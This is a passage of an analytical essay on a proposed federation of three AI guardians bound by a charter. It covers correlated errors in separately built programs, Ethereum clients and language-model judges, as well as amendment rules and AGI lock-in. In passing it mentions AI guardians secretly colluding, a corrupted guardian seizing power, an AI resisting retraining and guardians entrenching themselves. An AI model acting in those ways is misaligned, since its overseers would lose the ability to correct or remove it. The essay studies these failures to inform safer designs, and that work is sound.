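Hart's account also shows how such an order breaks down. A rule of recognition exists only while officials share it. Hart accepted that courts sometimes decide doubtful questions about the rule itself, including questions about their own powers, and that such rulings gain their authority when they are accepted afterwards. Courts can settle these questions because officials agree about nearly everything else. In 1861, officials in eleven states no longer agreed with the rest about which government was theirs, and legal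 argument could not restore the shared practice.

A country has thousands of judges, clerks and police officers who go on applying ordinary law while a few disputes remain unsettled. The federation's only officials are its three guardians, so a single dissenter is a third of the total, and there is much less agreement to fall back on. If A and B read a clause one way and C reads it another, there is no wider community of officials whose practice could show which reading is the departure.

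Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, shows why a federation's rules for amending its agreement need particular care. In December 1865, the government counted the votes of eight former Confederate states towards ratifying the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, while Congress refused to seat the representatives they had elected. Congress later required most of the former Confederate states to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment before they could regain their seats. Defeated states could therefore consent to constitutional changes while they had no vote on ordinary federal laws, and their consent was hardly free.

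The guardians' charter leaves the same question open. A disarmed guardian that keeps its vote can obstruct the others, but if it loses its vote, A and B can disarm C and then rewrite the charter without C's consent. The charter could let a disarmed guardian's builder or a human court cast the guardian's vote until a replacement is ready.

### Where the comparison fails

Madison required a constitution to do more than divide power well. Before asking whether the new government was federal, he asked whether it was republican, meaning that its powers came from the great body of the people and its officials served for limited terms or during good behaviour. Both levels of government drew their authority from the same voters, who could replace the officials of either. The guardians' charter fails this test unless humans can appoint and remove the guardians. Otherwise, the federation is more like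 Venice, which Madison said was called a republic although a few hereditary nobles held absolute power.

The American states also had outside rivals. Fear of foreign powers gave them a reason to unite and settle their quarrels, but a reluctant state also had alternatives to joining. Deudney mentions that before Vermont joined in 1791, influential Vermonters discussed becoming a British protectorate or a neutral country like Switzerland. A worldwide federation would have no outside enemy to unite its members, and they would have no such alternatives. Deudney sees the lack of an enemy as an advantage, but it also removes one of the forces that held together the American union, his main example.

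Free citizens could move to another state or leave the country. Enslaved people had no such right, but many thousands escaped to Canada, where American law could not reach them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* warns that a world government would end this kind of "foot voting", and Bostrom gives a similar warning about a bad singleton. If the guardians wrongly banned some useful line of research everywhere, people would have nowhere to continue it and show that the ban was a mistake.

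The thirteen original states had just won a war together, and most of their leaders shared a language and a legal tradition. The builders of A, B and C might trust each other no more than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. That year, as Craig recounts, the American government proposed international control of atomic energy, with punishment by the UN Security Council that no country could veto. Soviet leaders, who were already working on a bomb, would have had to submit to a judge that their rival dominated, and they refused. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that even a 99 per cent guarantee against Soviet cheating was not good enough. Madison had said that hardly anyone would dispute where the tribunal belonged, but in 1946 this was the point on which the two countries were least likely to agree.

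The largest difference may be the time available to respond. South Carolina's convention gave about ten weeks' notice before its ordinance took effect, and politicians in Washington used that time to start work on a compromise. If A and B accuse C while a virus is spreading, they may have to decide within minutes whether to wait for a judge.

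## Separately built programs and models that fail together

When A and B both accuse C of breaking the charter, their agreement is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Likewise, the unanimity rule's three consents protect people much better than one only if the guardians go wrong on different occasions. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether separately built systems fail on different occasions. Their failures usually overlap, though the amount of overlap varies a great deal.

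### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. If two versions each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million runs. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used a form of this idea. It ran two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

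Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and every program had to pass 200 tests to be included in the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

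Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst got more than 99 per cent of the tests right. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Three or more would have been expected to fail together less than once in the whole experiment, but they did so on 704 tests, and on two tests eight versions failed together. Programs written by students at different universities also failed on the same tests. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, when chance would account for about two.

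Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They didn't blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. They also suggested that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, the faults that remain in A, B and C after years of careful testing may be mostly shared.

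Knight and Leveson tested one small program and concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some of the method's advocates attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) gave the same specification to AI systems that write software. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million trials, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Among pairs of programs that came from different coding tools and each failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs calculated the circle through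 three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a trio that decided by majority failed 131 times. But more than half of all the individual failures came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. So voting was very good at overruling one bad member, but it couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three shared. That is encouraging if the main worry is that one guardian will go rogue, but much less so if the worry is that their builders have all misunderstood something.

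### Two faults in Ethereum

Ethereum, a public ledger that a large network of computers maintains without a central operator, relies on programs that several teams write separately to the same specification. Participants called validators deposit money and vote on each new block of transactions. A block becomes final, and practically irreversible, once validators with two thirds of the deposits have backed it. Each validator chooses one program, called an execution client, to check the transactions and another, called a consensus client, to handle the voting.

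Ethereum's developers try out upgrades on test networks first. On 24 February 2025, shortly after an upgrade to the Holesky test network, the execution clients Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted an invalid block, as Seri-Levi recounts in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*. All three had the wrong address for the account that receives validators' deposits. According to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*, only two of the five teams had set it correctly. Their clients, Erigon and Reth, rejected the block, but most validators were running the other three, so a large majority voted for it.

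The three teams' programs accepted the same invalid block even though they did not all use the same wrong address. According to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*, some defaulted to a string of zeros and others used the address from Ethereum's main network. The common cause seems to have been a gap in the specification. Besu's developers found that the relevant document gave only the main network's address, according to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses*.

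The fault also affected Lighthouse, a consensus client that didn't contain it. Lighthouse follows the chain with the most votes, so computers running it became stuck on the invalid one. The three teams quickly corrected the address, but this didn't undo the votes. Lighthouse's developers had to add a command for rejecting a particular block and a way for operators to connect manually to computers on the valid chain. People rescued the network by overriding its normal rules, which would be impossible if no one could change those rules.

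A fault on the main network on 4 December 2025 was much less serious. Nearly all computers running Prysm, another consensus client, became overloaded while checking certain outdated votes. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, reports that the network missed 248 of 1,344 opportunities to add a block and that participation in voting fell as low as 75 per cent. The other clients kept working, blocks continued to become final, and ordinary users noticed little. Prysm's developers announced a workaround within two hours, and participation was back above 95 per cent less than three hours after that.

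Offchain Labs credits the variety of clients with helping Ethereum survive the fault in Prysm. It explains that if more than a third of the network had been running Prysm, blocks would have temporarily stopped becoming final, and that a fault in a client with more than two thirds of the network could make an invalid chain final. Lighthouse's share may have risen above 56 per cent after the incident, which would make Ethereum more dependent on that client.

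The two incidents differ in kind as well as in scale, because Prysm's computers largely stopped voting, while the Holesky programs voted for something wrong. The guardians' charter deals badly with both kinds of failure. If C stops responding, as Prysm did, no major protective action can go ahead, whereas Ethereum needs only two thirds of the votes. If a gap in the charter misleads A, B and C, as the gap in the specification misled three teams, they will all consent to the wrong action and the unanimity rule won't stop it. Letting any two guardians act would allow action when one doesn't respond, but then two faulty guardians would be enough to cause harm.

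Different programs can also share a weakness without sharing a setting. In May 2023, a flood of outdated votes overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku. Only about a third of the network was running Prysm, yet participation at one point fell to 31 per cent. Lighthouse kept running because it discarded those votes. Offchain Labs concedes that this was the better choice that day, but says it would have caused trouble if the network had split into competing chains. Ethereum benefited from having both designs because nobody knew in advance which would work better in the next emergency.

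### Language models that make the same mistakes

The guardians would probably be more like today's language models than like hand-written programs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared such models on three datasets: 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, 71 on another, and 20 that rated how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions. For the multiple-choice questions, they compared each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong.

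In the set with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same answer a third of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60 per cent of the time. In the larger set, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more mistakes in common. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when company and architecture were held constant. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer more than 99 per cent of the time when both were wrong.

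Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what this means for AI systems that check each other. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise merely because two models are good. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they match on 82 per cent by luck. An older measure, which they built on, takes the matches beyond luck as a share of the most there could be:

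similarity = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

If the two models match on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after accounting for the models' real accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family 71 per cent correct and a rival 67 per cent, although the rival had done clearly better when both answered the same questions in multiple-choice form. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on multiple-choice questions and didn't establish what causes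 the similarity. If the trend continues, though, B will get worse at spotting A's errors as both become more powerful and those errors matter more.

These studies mainly measure whether two models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer. When the guardians vote yes or no, any two that are wrong agree automatically, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which had to pick the better of two answers in 400 comparisons. Each was right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

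n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For three judges and a correlation of 0.56, this gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4, so a unanimous verdict from the three carries about as much evidence as one from 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help in these tests, because the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Google models.

Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting, which is closer to what guardians would do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates. By the formula above,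 30 answers with that correlation are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones.

The evidence is mixed. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the error patterns of eight models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. In the forecasting study, models from the same two families had a correlation of 0.74. The two results don't contradict each other, because the model versions and tasks differed. They suggest that no single number describes how independent two models are, and that builders would have to measure independence on the guardians' actual work.

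Comparing models in pairs can also miss how often all of them fail together, which matters most for a unanimity rule. Suppose A and B each fail half the time, independently, and C fails whenever both of them fail or neither does. Any two of the three are independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time, whereas full independence would give an eighth. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails. Chen also found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 5.2 per cent of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as often as their pairwise correlations implied. That is only 17 problems, and a few may have errors in the answer key, which would make every model appear to fail.

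Builders could try to make the guardians different from one another. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with weaker, openly available ones. Adding five weaker models to a group of six leading ones raised the group from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the three leading models from different companies still gave more accurate majority verdicts than this mixed group, so some of the extra independence came with worse judgement. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends checks that use different methods altogether, such as human review and fixed rules. It also warns that a shared failure looks like successful confirmation, since every system reports the same conclusion and none raises an alarm.

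Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, make a related case for diverse teams of AI systems in science. They describe how an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers. Research on the idea nearly stopped until a few dissenters showed that bacteria can cause ulcers. This was in effect a common-cause failure, because thousands of separate researchers had relied on the same mistaken assumption. A dissenting guardian could correct a shared error in the federation too, but only if its builders hadn't trained it on the same assumption as the others.

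### Tests for a concealed singleton

In *The Multilarity*, Reilly (2026) proposes ways to check whether a group of AI systems that looks plural is really a "concealed singleton". The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Reilly submitted it as an individual in July 2026, and it expires in January 2027. It has no official standing, and the Task Force has not endorsed it.

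Under the proposal, two systems count as separate only if they differ in most of seven respects: the models they descend from, their training data, their later training by reinforcement, who controls them, who holds their cryptographic keys, the country they operate in, and their hardware. A further measure counts independent lines of descent. If each guardian has a third of the federation's capability, and A and B descend from one model while C descends from another, the shares of the two lines are 2/3 and 1/3. The effective number of lines is then

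1/((2/3)² + (1/3)²) = 1.8.

The second measure is needed because the test of seven respects is easy to pass. Two copies of one model, run by different companies in different countries on different hardware and with separate keys, would differ in four of the seven. Even models with separate lines of descent might not fail independently, because leading models from different companies make so many of the same errors. It is therefore easier to use records of where a system came from to detect a fake federation than to show that the members of a real one fail independently.

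The phrase "concealed singleton" also conflates the two questions about federations, which are whether one agency decides at the top and which single fault could defeat the federation. Shared errors affect only the second. Three guardians that misjudge the same viruses don't become a single agency as a result, any more than three doctors who trained from the same faulty textbook do. The guardians' goals may still conflict, and each may still refuse the others.

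### The chance of harmful joint action

A simple formula can combine these kinds of failure. Suppose each guardian has a chance p, over some fixed period, of failing in a way that makes it consent to a harmful action. A share β of those failures has a common cause that affects all three guardians at once, such as a flaw in a training method that all their builders used. The remaining failures have causes specific to one guardian. There is also a chance c that the agreement itself misdirects all three. For example, the charter might define a dangerous laboratory so broadly that the guardians shut down the world's vaccine research by following it.

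The guardians can then take a harmful action together in three ways. The agreement misdirects them with probability c. A common cause corrupts them all with probability βp. And since each fails by itself with probability (1 − β)p, they all happen to do so in the same period with the cube of that probability. When these chances are small, one can simply add them:

P ≈ c + βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

Let p be 0.01, β be 0.1 and c be 0.002. These inputs are invented, since nobody knows the real values. The result is

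0.002 + 0.001 + 0.0000007 ≈ 0.003.

A single guardian with no charter would have a 0.01 chance of failure, and three fully independent guardians under a perfect charter would have a 0.000001 chance. On these numbers, the federation is about three times as safe as one guardian, but a designer who assumed independence and a perfect charter would have expected it to be ten thousand times as safe.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from c and βp, so adding guardians hardly helps. Using ten guardians instead of three nearly eliminates the last term, but that term was already less than a thousandth of the total. The table shows what happens if the builders improve the agreement or the guardians' independence.

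| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Faultless agreement (c = 0) | Imperfect agreement (c = 0.002) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 0.56 | 0.0056 | 0.0076 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.012 |

The value 0.56 comes from the judges that Hossain and colleagues tested. When failures are rare, β nearly equals the correlation between two guardians' failures, so guardians as alike as those judges would have a β of about 0.56. A federation of them would be only slightly safer than a single guardian. Those judges compared chatbot answers, though, and guardians with carefully separated designs might do better. If the guardians secretly cooperated, β would be close to 1 whatever their designs.

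In the bottom right cell, the federation is more dangerous than one guardian. This happens whenever c is greater than about (1 − β)p, which is 0.009 for the original numbers. The comparison is a little unfair to federations, because a lone guardian's instructions could also be wrong. If p already includes that risk, part of c isn't an extra risk of having a federation. The rest of c is extra, because only a federation needs rules about voting, accusations and disarming, and those rules may contain errors.

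The formula also assumes that a common cause always affects all three guardians. Some causes would affect only two, as when A and B use the same brand of chip and C doesn't. Under the unanimity rule, the harm would then occur only if C also failed. If C's failures were independent of the others', a 0.001 chance that A and B fail together would become a 0.00001 chance that all three do. Keeping even one guardian independent therefore greatly reduces the risk, provided that the other two can't disarm it first.

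The formula doesn't cover failure to act. If each guardian has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly withholding consent to a rescue, and they do so independently, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 3 per cent. Shared faults slightly reduce this figure, because several guardians then fail on the same occasion instead of on different ones. If all their faults were shared, it would fall to 1 per cent. Because similarity between guardians makes harmful action more likely but failure to act less likely, a designer can't judge a federation by a single failure rate.

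Finding the real value of β would be hard. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find which mistakes a group of models shares, but nobody has a set of real catastrophes on which to test guardians. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently. For example, confirming that three guardians jointly fail only once in a million cases would take several million realistic trials. Ten thousand simulated emergencies without a joint failure would show only that the chance of one is probably below about 3 in 10,000, and only for emergencies like those in the simulation.

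## A constitution that AI systems enforce indefinitely

A faulty charter would do limited harm if somebody could correct it within a few years. People correct most bad laws eventually, because lawmakers die or lose office and their successors repeal the law or read it differently. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could end this process of correction. According to the paper, AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed statements of many kinds of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

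This is an extreme case of lock-in, in which some feature of the world becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature as locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Their definition covers rulers who could change the constitution at any time but never will. The guardians may be in that position, since A, B and C can always amend their charter together.

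### How a constitution could outlast its authors

The philosopher William MacAskill retells the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He supposes that after the arrival of AGI one country, alliance or world government dominates the rest and wants to keep its constitution permanently. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It builds every military and police machine to obey the constitution, to watch for attempts to build machines that don't, and to refer doubtful cases to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. The enforcing AIs will change as they learn, so from time to time it reloads the original AGI and checks whether their goals have changed.

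The stored original also helps with cases the drafters never imagined. American judges have to guess what Madison and Hamilton would have thought about a new technology. MacAskill compares reloading the original to conjuring their ghosts and asking them. The institution would therefore preserve what the drafters meant as well as what they wrote.

Comparing copies can make such a system last a very long time. Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, independently of the others, and that once a year the majority's version replaces any copy that differs. With three copies, a majority would become corrupted in the same year about once in 3,400 years. With seven, this would happen about once in 3 million years, and with fifteen, less than once in a trillion years.

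Those figures, like the safety of the guardians, depend on failures being independent. If a fault corrupted every copy at once every 10,000 years on average, the system would last about 10,000 years no matter how many copies it had. Like the plan for Consensus-1, the argument also assumes that people can align an AGI with a text.

Even an uncorrupted system could fall to a rebellion, a natural disaster, an unforeseen technology or a foreign power. MacAskill expects advanced technology to weaken each of these threats. Rulers could prevent rebellions and predict most disasters, and once a civilisation had invented nearly everything possible, new technology would no longer destabilise it. A dominant power would have no strong rivals, although it might still meet an alien civilisation or decide to give up its power. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lasting stability would be feasible,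 which leaves open whether anyone will choose it.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century may matter more than any other, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". History gives some support to this doubt, because hardly any institution has lasted even two thousand years. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles into a slot. This analogy shows that change could stop, but not that it will. The guardians' charter could still be dangerous without lasting a million years, because a mistake that nobody can correct for two centuries could be enough.

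A federation can lock in a constitution without a dominant power above it. According to *What is lock in*, Riedel once defined lock-in using Bostrom's concept of a singleton: if an AGI singleton has stable values, those values are locked in. MacAskill describes another route, in which two countries sign a treaty and verify that all the military and police AIs on both sides are loyal to it. He also thinks that several powers could hold their positions indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. So even if A, B and C are not a singleton, their charter could be as permanent as a singleton's.

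### A mistake that every guardian obeys

Suppose the charter defines a threat as anything that could kill a million people within a year. The drafters rejected a wider definition because they didn't want machines ruling on birth rates, diets or ways of life. Thirty years later, a company releases an engineered microbe that protects crops. The microbe spreads around the world and turns out to reduce human fertility, so that each generation is 40 per cent smaller than the last. After five generations the population would be about 8 per cent of its former size, and after ten about 0.6 per cent.

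The microbe kills nobody, so it isn't a threat under the charter. The company's government disputes the evidence and lets production continue, and neighbouring countries prepare to bomb the factories. The resulting war could kill a million people within a year, so it qualifies as a threat. The guardians all consent to stopping the neighbours, which protects the factories.

| Check | What would trigger it | What happens |
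|---|---|---|
| Mutual monitoring | A guardian departs from the charter | None does |
| Unanimous consent | A guardian thinks the definition doesn't fit the case | All three apply it correctly |
| Power to disarm | A guardian breaks a rule | None does |
| Comparison with the stored original | A guardian's reading has drifted | All three read the charter as its drafters did |

Suppose C concludes that the definition is wrong. If it closes the factories by itself, it breaks the charter, and A and B may disarm it. It can propose an amendment, but A and B's goal is to enforce the charter, and nothing in the charter implies that the charter is mistaken. C's one lawful move is to withhold its consent to stopping the neighbours. The neighbours could then bomb the factories, at the risk of the kind of war the drafters most wanted to prevent.

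If the builders also compare each guardian with a stored original, C may not get even that far. Its wish to widen the definition would look like drift, and the remedy for drift is to restore the old version. The precaution is sensible because a corrupted guardian might want a wider definition as a pretext for seizing laboratories. But A and B would have to judge whether C's proposal was wise, and they can't learn that from a check on loyalty to the charter.

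The stored original doesn't help here because the drafters limited the definition on purpose. It is more useful than a bare text when drafters have only chosen their words badly. If they had simply forgotten about fertility, A and B could reload the original, ask whether the drafters would have wanted to stop the microbe, and act on the answer. But Madison and Hamilton both supported a Constitution that required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and if anyone could have consulted them in 1850, they could have confirmed that the clause meant what it said.

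### Strict and loose rules for amendment

Making a charter easier to amend makes its mistakes easier to fix, but also makes it easier for a faction to take control lawfully. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the guardians review the charter every 20 years. At each review, each guardian has a 60 per cent chance of recognising a needed repair and a 2 per cent chance of being corrupted and wanting to rewrite the charter for its own ends. All these chances are independent, and corrupted guardians cooperate.

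| Votes needed to amend | Chance that a needed repair passes | Chance that corrupted guardians can rewrite the charter |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 22% | 0.0008% |
| Any two | 65% | 0.12% |
| Any one | 94% | 6% |

The unanimity rule initially seems to work well, since a repair would take fewer than five reviews on average, or a little over ninety years. Under the two-vote rule, the chance of a takeover would reach about 6 per cent over a thousand years and 45 per cent over ten thousand. A takeover would also be harder to undo than a missed repair, because the winners could raise the threshold for the next amendment.

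But the calculation assumes that each review is an independent chance to notice the mistake. If A misses it because of its training, A will probably miss it again in 20 years, and in 200. A guardian may also notice a mistake and benefit from it. Van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter* presents the founding of the United Nations as one of the most salient modern precedents for an agreement about advanced AI. The UN has this problem because all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify any amendment to its Charter, so each can block the removal of its own veto.

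Democracy Without Borders, which wants to reform the UN, recommends going around such amendment rules, as the American convention of 1787 did. This method is promising for states, but it worked in 1787 partly because the Articles of Confederation had no army to defend them. AI systems with the goal of enforcing their charter would treat a rival charter as a challenge and suppress it.

There is also a case for strict rules despite this danger. Some mistakes are so bad that a civilisation may reasonably want to make them impossible, such as bringing back slavery or building a weapon that could kill everyone. MacAskill notes that leaving one's values open to change can seem reckless, since a fascist movement might one day take over. But fascists could use the same argument to justify protecting their own values from democracy.

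### Expiry dates

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes making major new institutions explicitly temporary, so that each lapses after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless reauthorised. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to Madison, arguing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements came into force four years later.

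The charter could also expire after the world has performed a set amount of computation, so that it would end sooner if the world were changing faster. Suppose the drafters set the limit at 20 years' worth of computation at the present rate. If the rate doubles every year, the charter will expire in a little under four years.

With an expiry date, the guardians' mistaken definition would lapse unless enough people wanted to keep it. However, the guardians must not be the ones who reauthorise it. MacAskill warns of "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. Three guardians could do the same without breaking a temporary charter, by making sure that nobody could run the world without them when it came up for renewal.

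Expiry also creates problems for the agreement itself, as Fin Moorhouse explains in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). If two powers know that their deal will soon end, each has a reason to race for a stronger bargaining position, and the deal may break down before it expires. If one power is ahead when it expires, the new terms will favour that power.

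Moorhouse gives an example in which each of two powers has an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources and otherwise gets 1 unit. Each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units:

½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log 100.

Both powers would much prefer a binding agreement that gave them 5,000 units each. But suppose the agreement expires when one of them has a 99 per cent chance of winning. The gamble is then worth about 9,100 units to that power, so it will refuse an even split and leave its rival fewer than 900.

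This is a good argument for making some lasting agreements early. It partly answers the objection in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* that treaties written now might be worse than those superintelligence could later help people write. By then, however, the stronger side might have no reason to sign one. The argument applies best to the division of resources, where both sides know roughly what they are giving up. It is weaker for a definition of "threat", because postponing that decision gives neither side a larger share.

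A charter could therefore set different durations for different clauses. The guardians could permanently promise not to attack one another's builders, while their definition of a threat expired every ten years. A clause could also end when a condition is met instead of on a fixed date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers the unsettled question of which conditions should determine when an agreement relaxes its limits on AI development. A condition such as "when people can verify the goals of an AI system" follows the purpose of the rule more closely than a date does, but someone must decide whether it has been met.

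### Amendment by people

Letting people amend the charter would address the fertility case most directly. Voters or their governments would see the birth rate falling and widen the definition, and the guardians would enforce the new one. The guardians' goal would need to include obeying valid amendments from the start, or they might resist amendments as Consensus-1 resists retraining.

The people with this power would then be the highest authority. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes this point about the first project to build AGI, which might grow into a world government without anybody planning it. The project's governing board would be the obvious body to interpret unclear parts of the AI's constitution and decide when to change it, and if the AI were powerful enough, the board would rule the world. Similarly, if a human assembly can rewrite the guardians' charter by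 a simple majority, that majority can turn all three guardians against the minority, even though the guardians have separate hardware and builders.

Forethought's paper therefore favors a coalition of democratic countries over a single government, so that if one country turns authoritarian the others can oppose it. It also proposes giving each country a fixed share of the votes, because if votes followed population, a country could take control by creating digital citizens or using robots to raise huge numbers of children. But fixed shares become unfair as real populations change, and the countries that benefit would probably resist correcting them, so the amendment dilemma also arises among the human voters.

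The voters' independence matters as much as their number. MacAskill points out that future rulers may be able to design the beings who succeed them, including their preferences, so that the population sincerely approves of the regime. An assembly of such beings could vote freely every year and never change anything. Ordinary people might also lose the ability to spot a bad charter. A commenter on *How to make the future better*, a shorter version of MacAskill's essay, expects AI persuasion to replace human debate and break whatever process has led people to better moral views. If the guardians supply most of the voters' information about the microbe, the voters may share the guardians' blind spot.

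An AI could act as the reviewer instead. Moorhouse suggests that the parties to a deal could agree to void it if a specified future AI model finds it ill-conceived. The model would have to distinguish decisions that were unwise given what people knew at the time from sound decisions that turned out badly. This could work well for private contracts. For the guardians' charter, however, control of the reviewing model would be as valuable as control of the guardians, so the model's builders would need the same precautions against corruption. The charter could contain a mistake about those precautions too.

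### Exit and protected variety

If nobody can fix the charter, people might still be able to leave its jurisdiction. A region that wanted a wider definition of "threat" could opt out and stop the microbe at its own border. Bostrom thought a bad singleton would remove this option.

Letting a region leave the charter is too dangerous for the guardians' main task, because the region could build the engineered virus that the guardians exist to stop, and the virus would spread beyond it. Exit is safer for rules whose effects stay local, such as rules about how people educate their children. It might also become safer in space, since MacAskill thinks that star systems could be very easy to defend. People who left for another star could live under their own charter, but nobody could correct that charter from outside either.

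Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep different societies within it. In the fertility case, suppose the guardians' charter let a local council in one isolated region ban any organism it chose. If the council banned the microbe, the region's birth rate would hold steady, and people elsewhere could see the difference. Moorhouse makes a related argument for dividing power between two systems, because people could compare them and the systems could compete and trade.

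Variety of this kind produces evidence that something is wrong, which the guardians' own checks failed to do. It can't amend the charter, so it has to be combined with one of the other remedies. It also requires the singleton to tolerate societies that it considers worse, some of which may be cruel to the people inside them. The guardians would have to decide how much cruelty justified intervention, and a mistake in that rule would apply in every region. The commenter who worried about AI persuasion adds that competition between societies may not help moral progress in future as it seems to have done in the past, because a competitive world could derail careful thought more easily.

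A charter could also make the guardians' powers easier to reduce than to extend. Any two guardians, or a majority of a human assembly, could remove a power, while adding one would require all three guardians and the assembly. This would help if the charter were too broad, such as one that shuts down vaccine research. It would make the fertility case worse, because fixing that charter requires giving the guardians more powers. A faction about to start a war could also use the easier rule to remove the guardians' power to stop wars.
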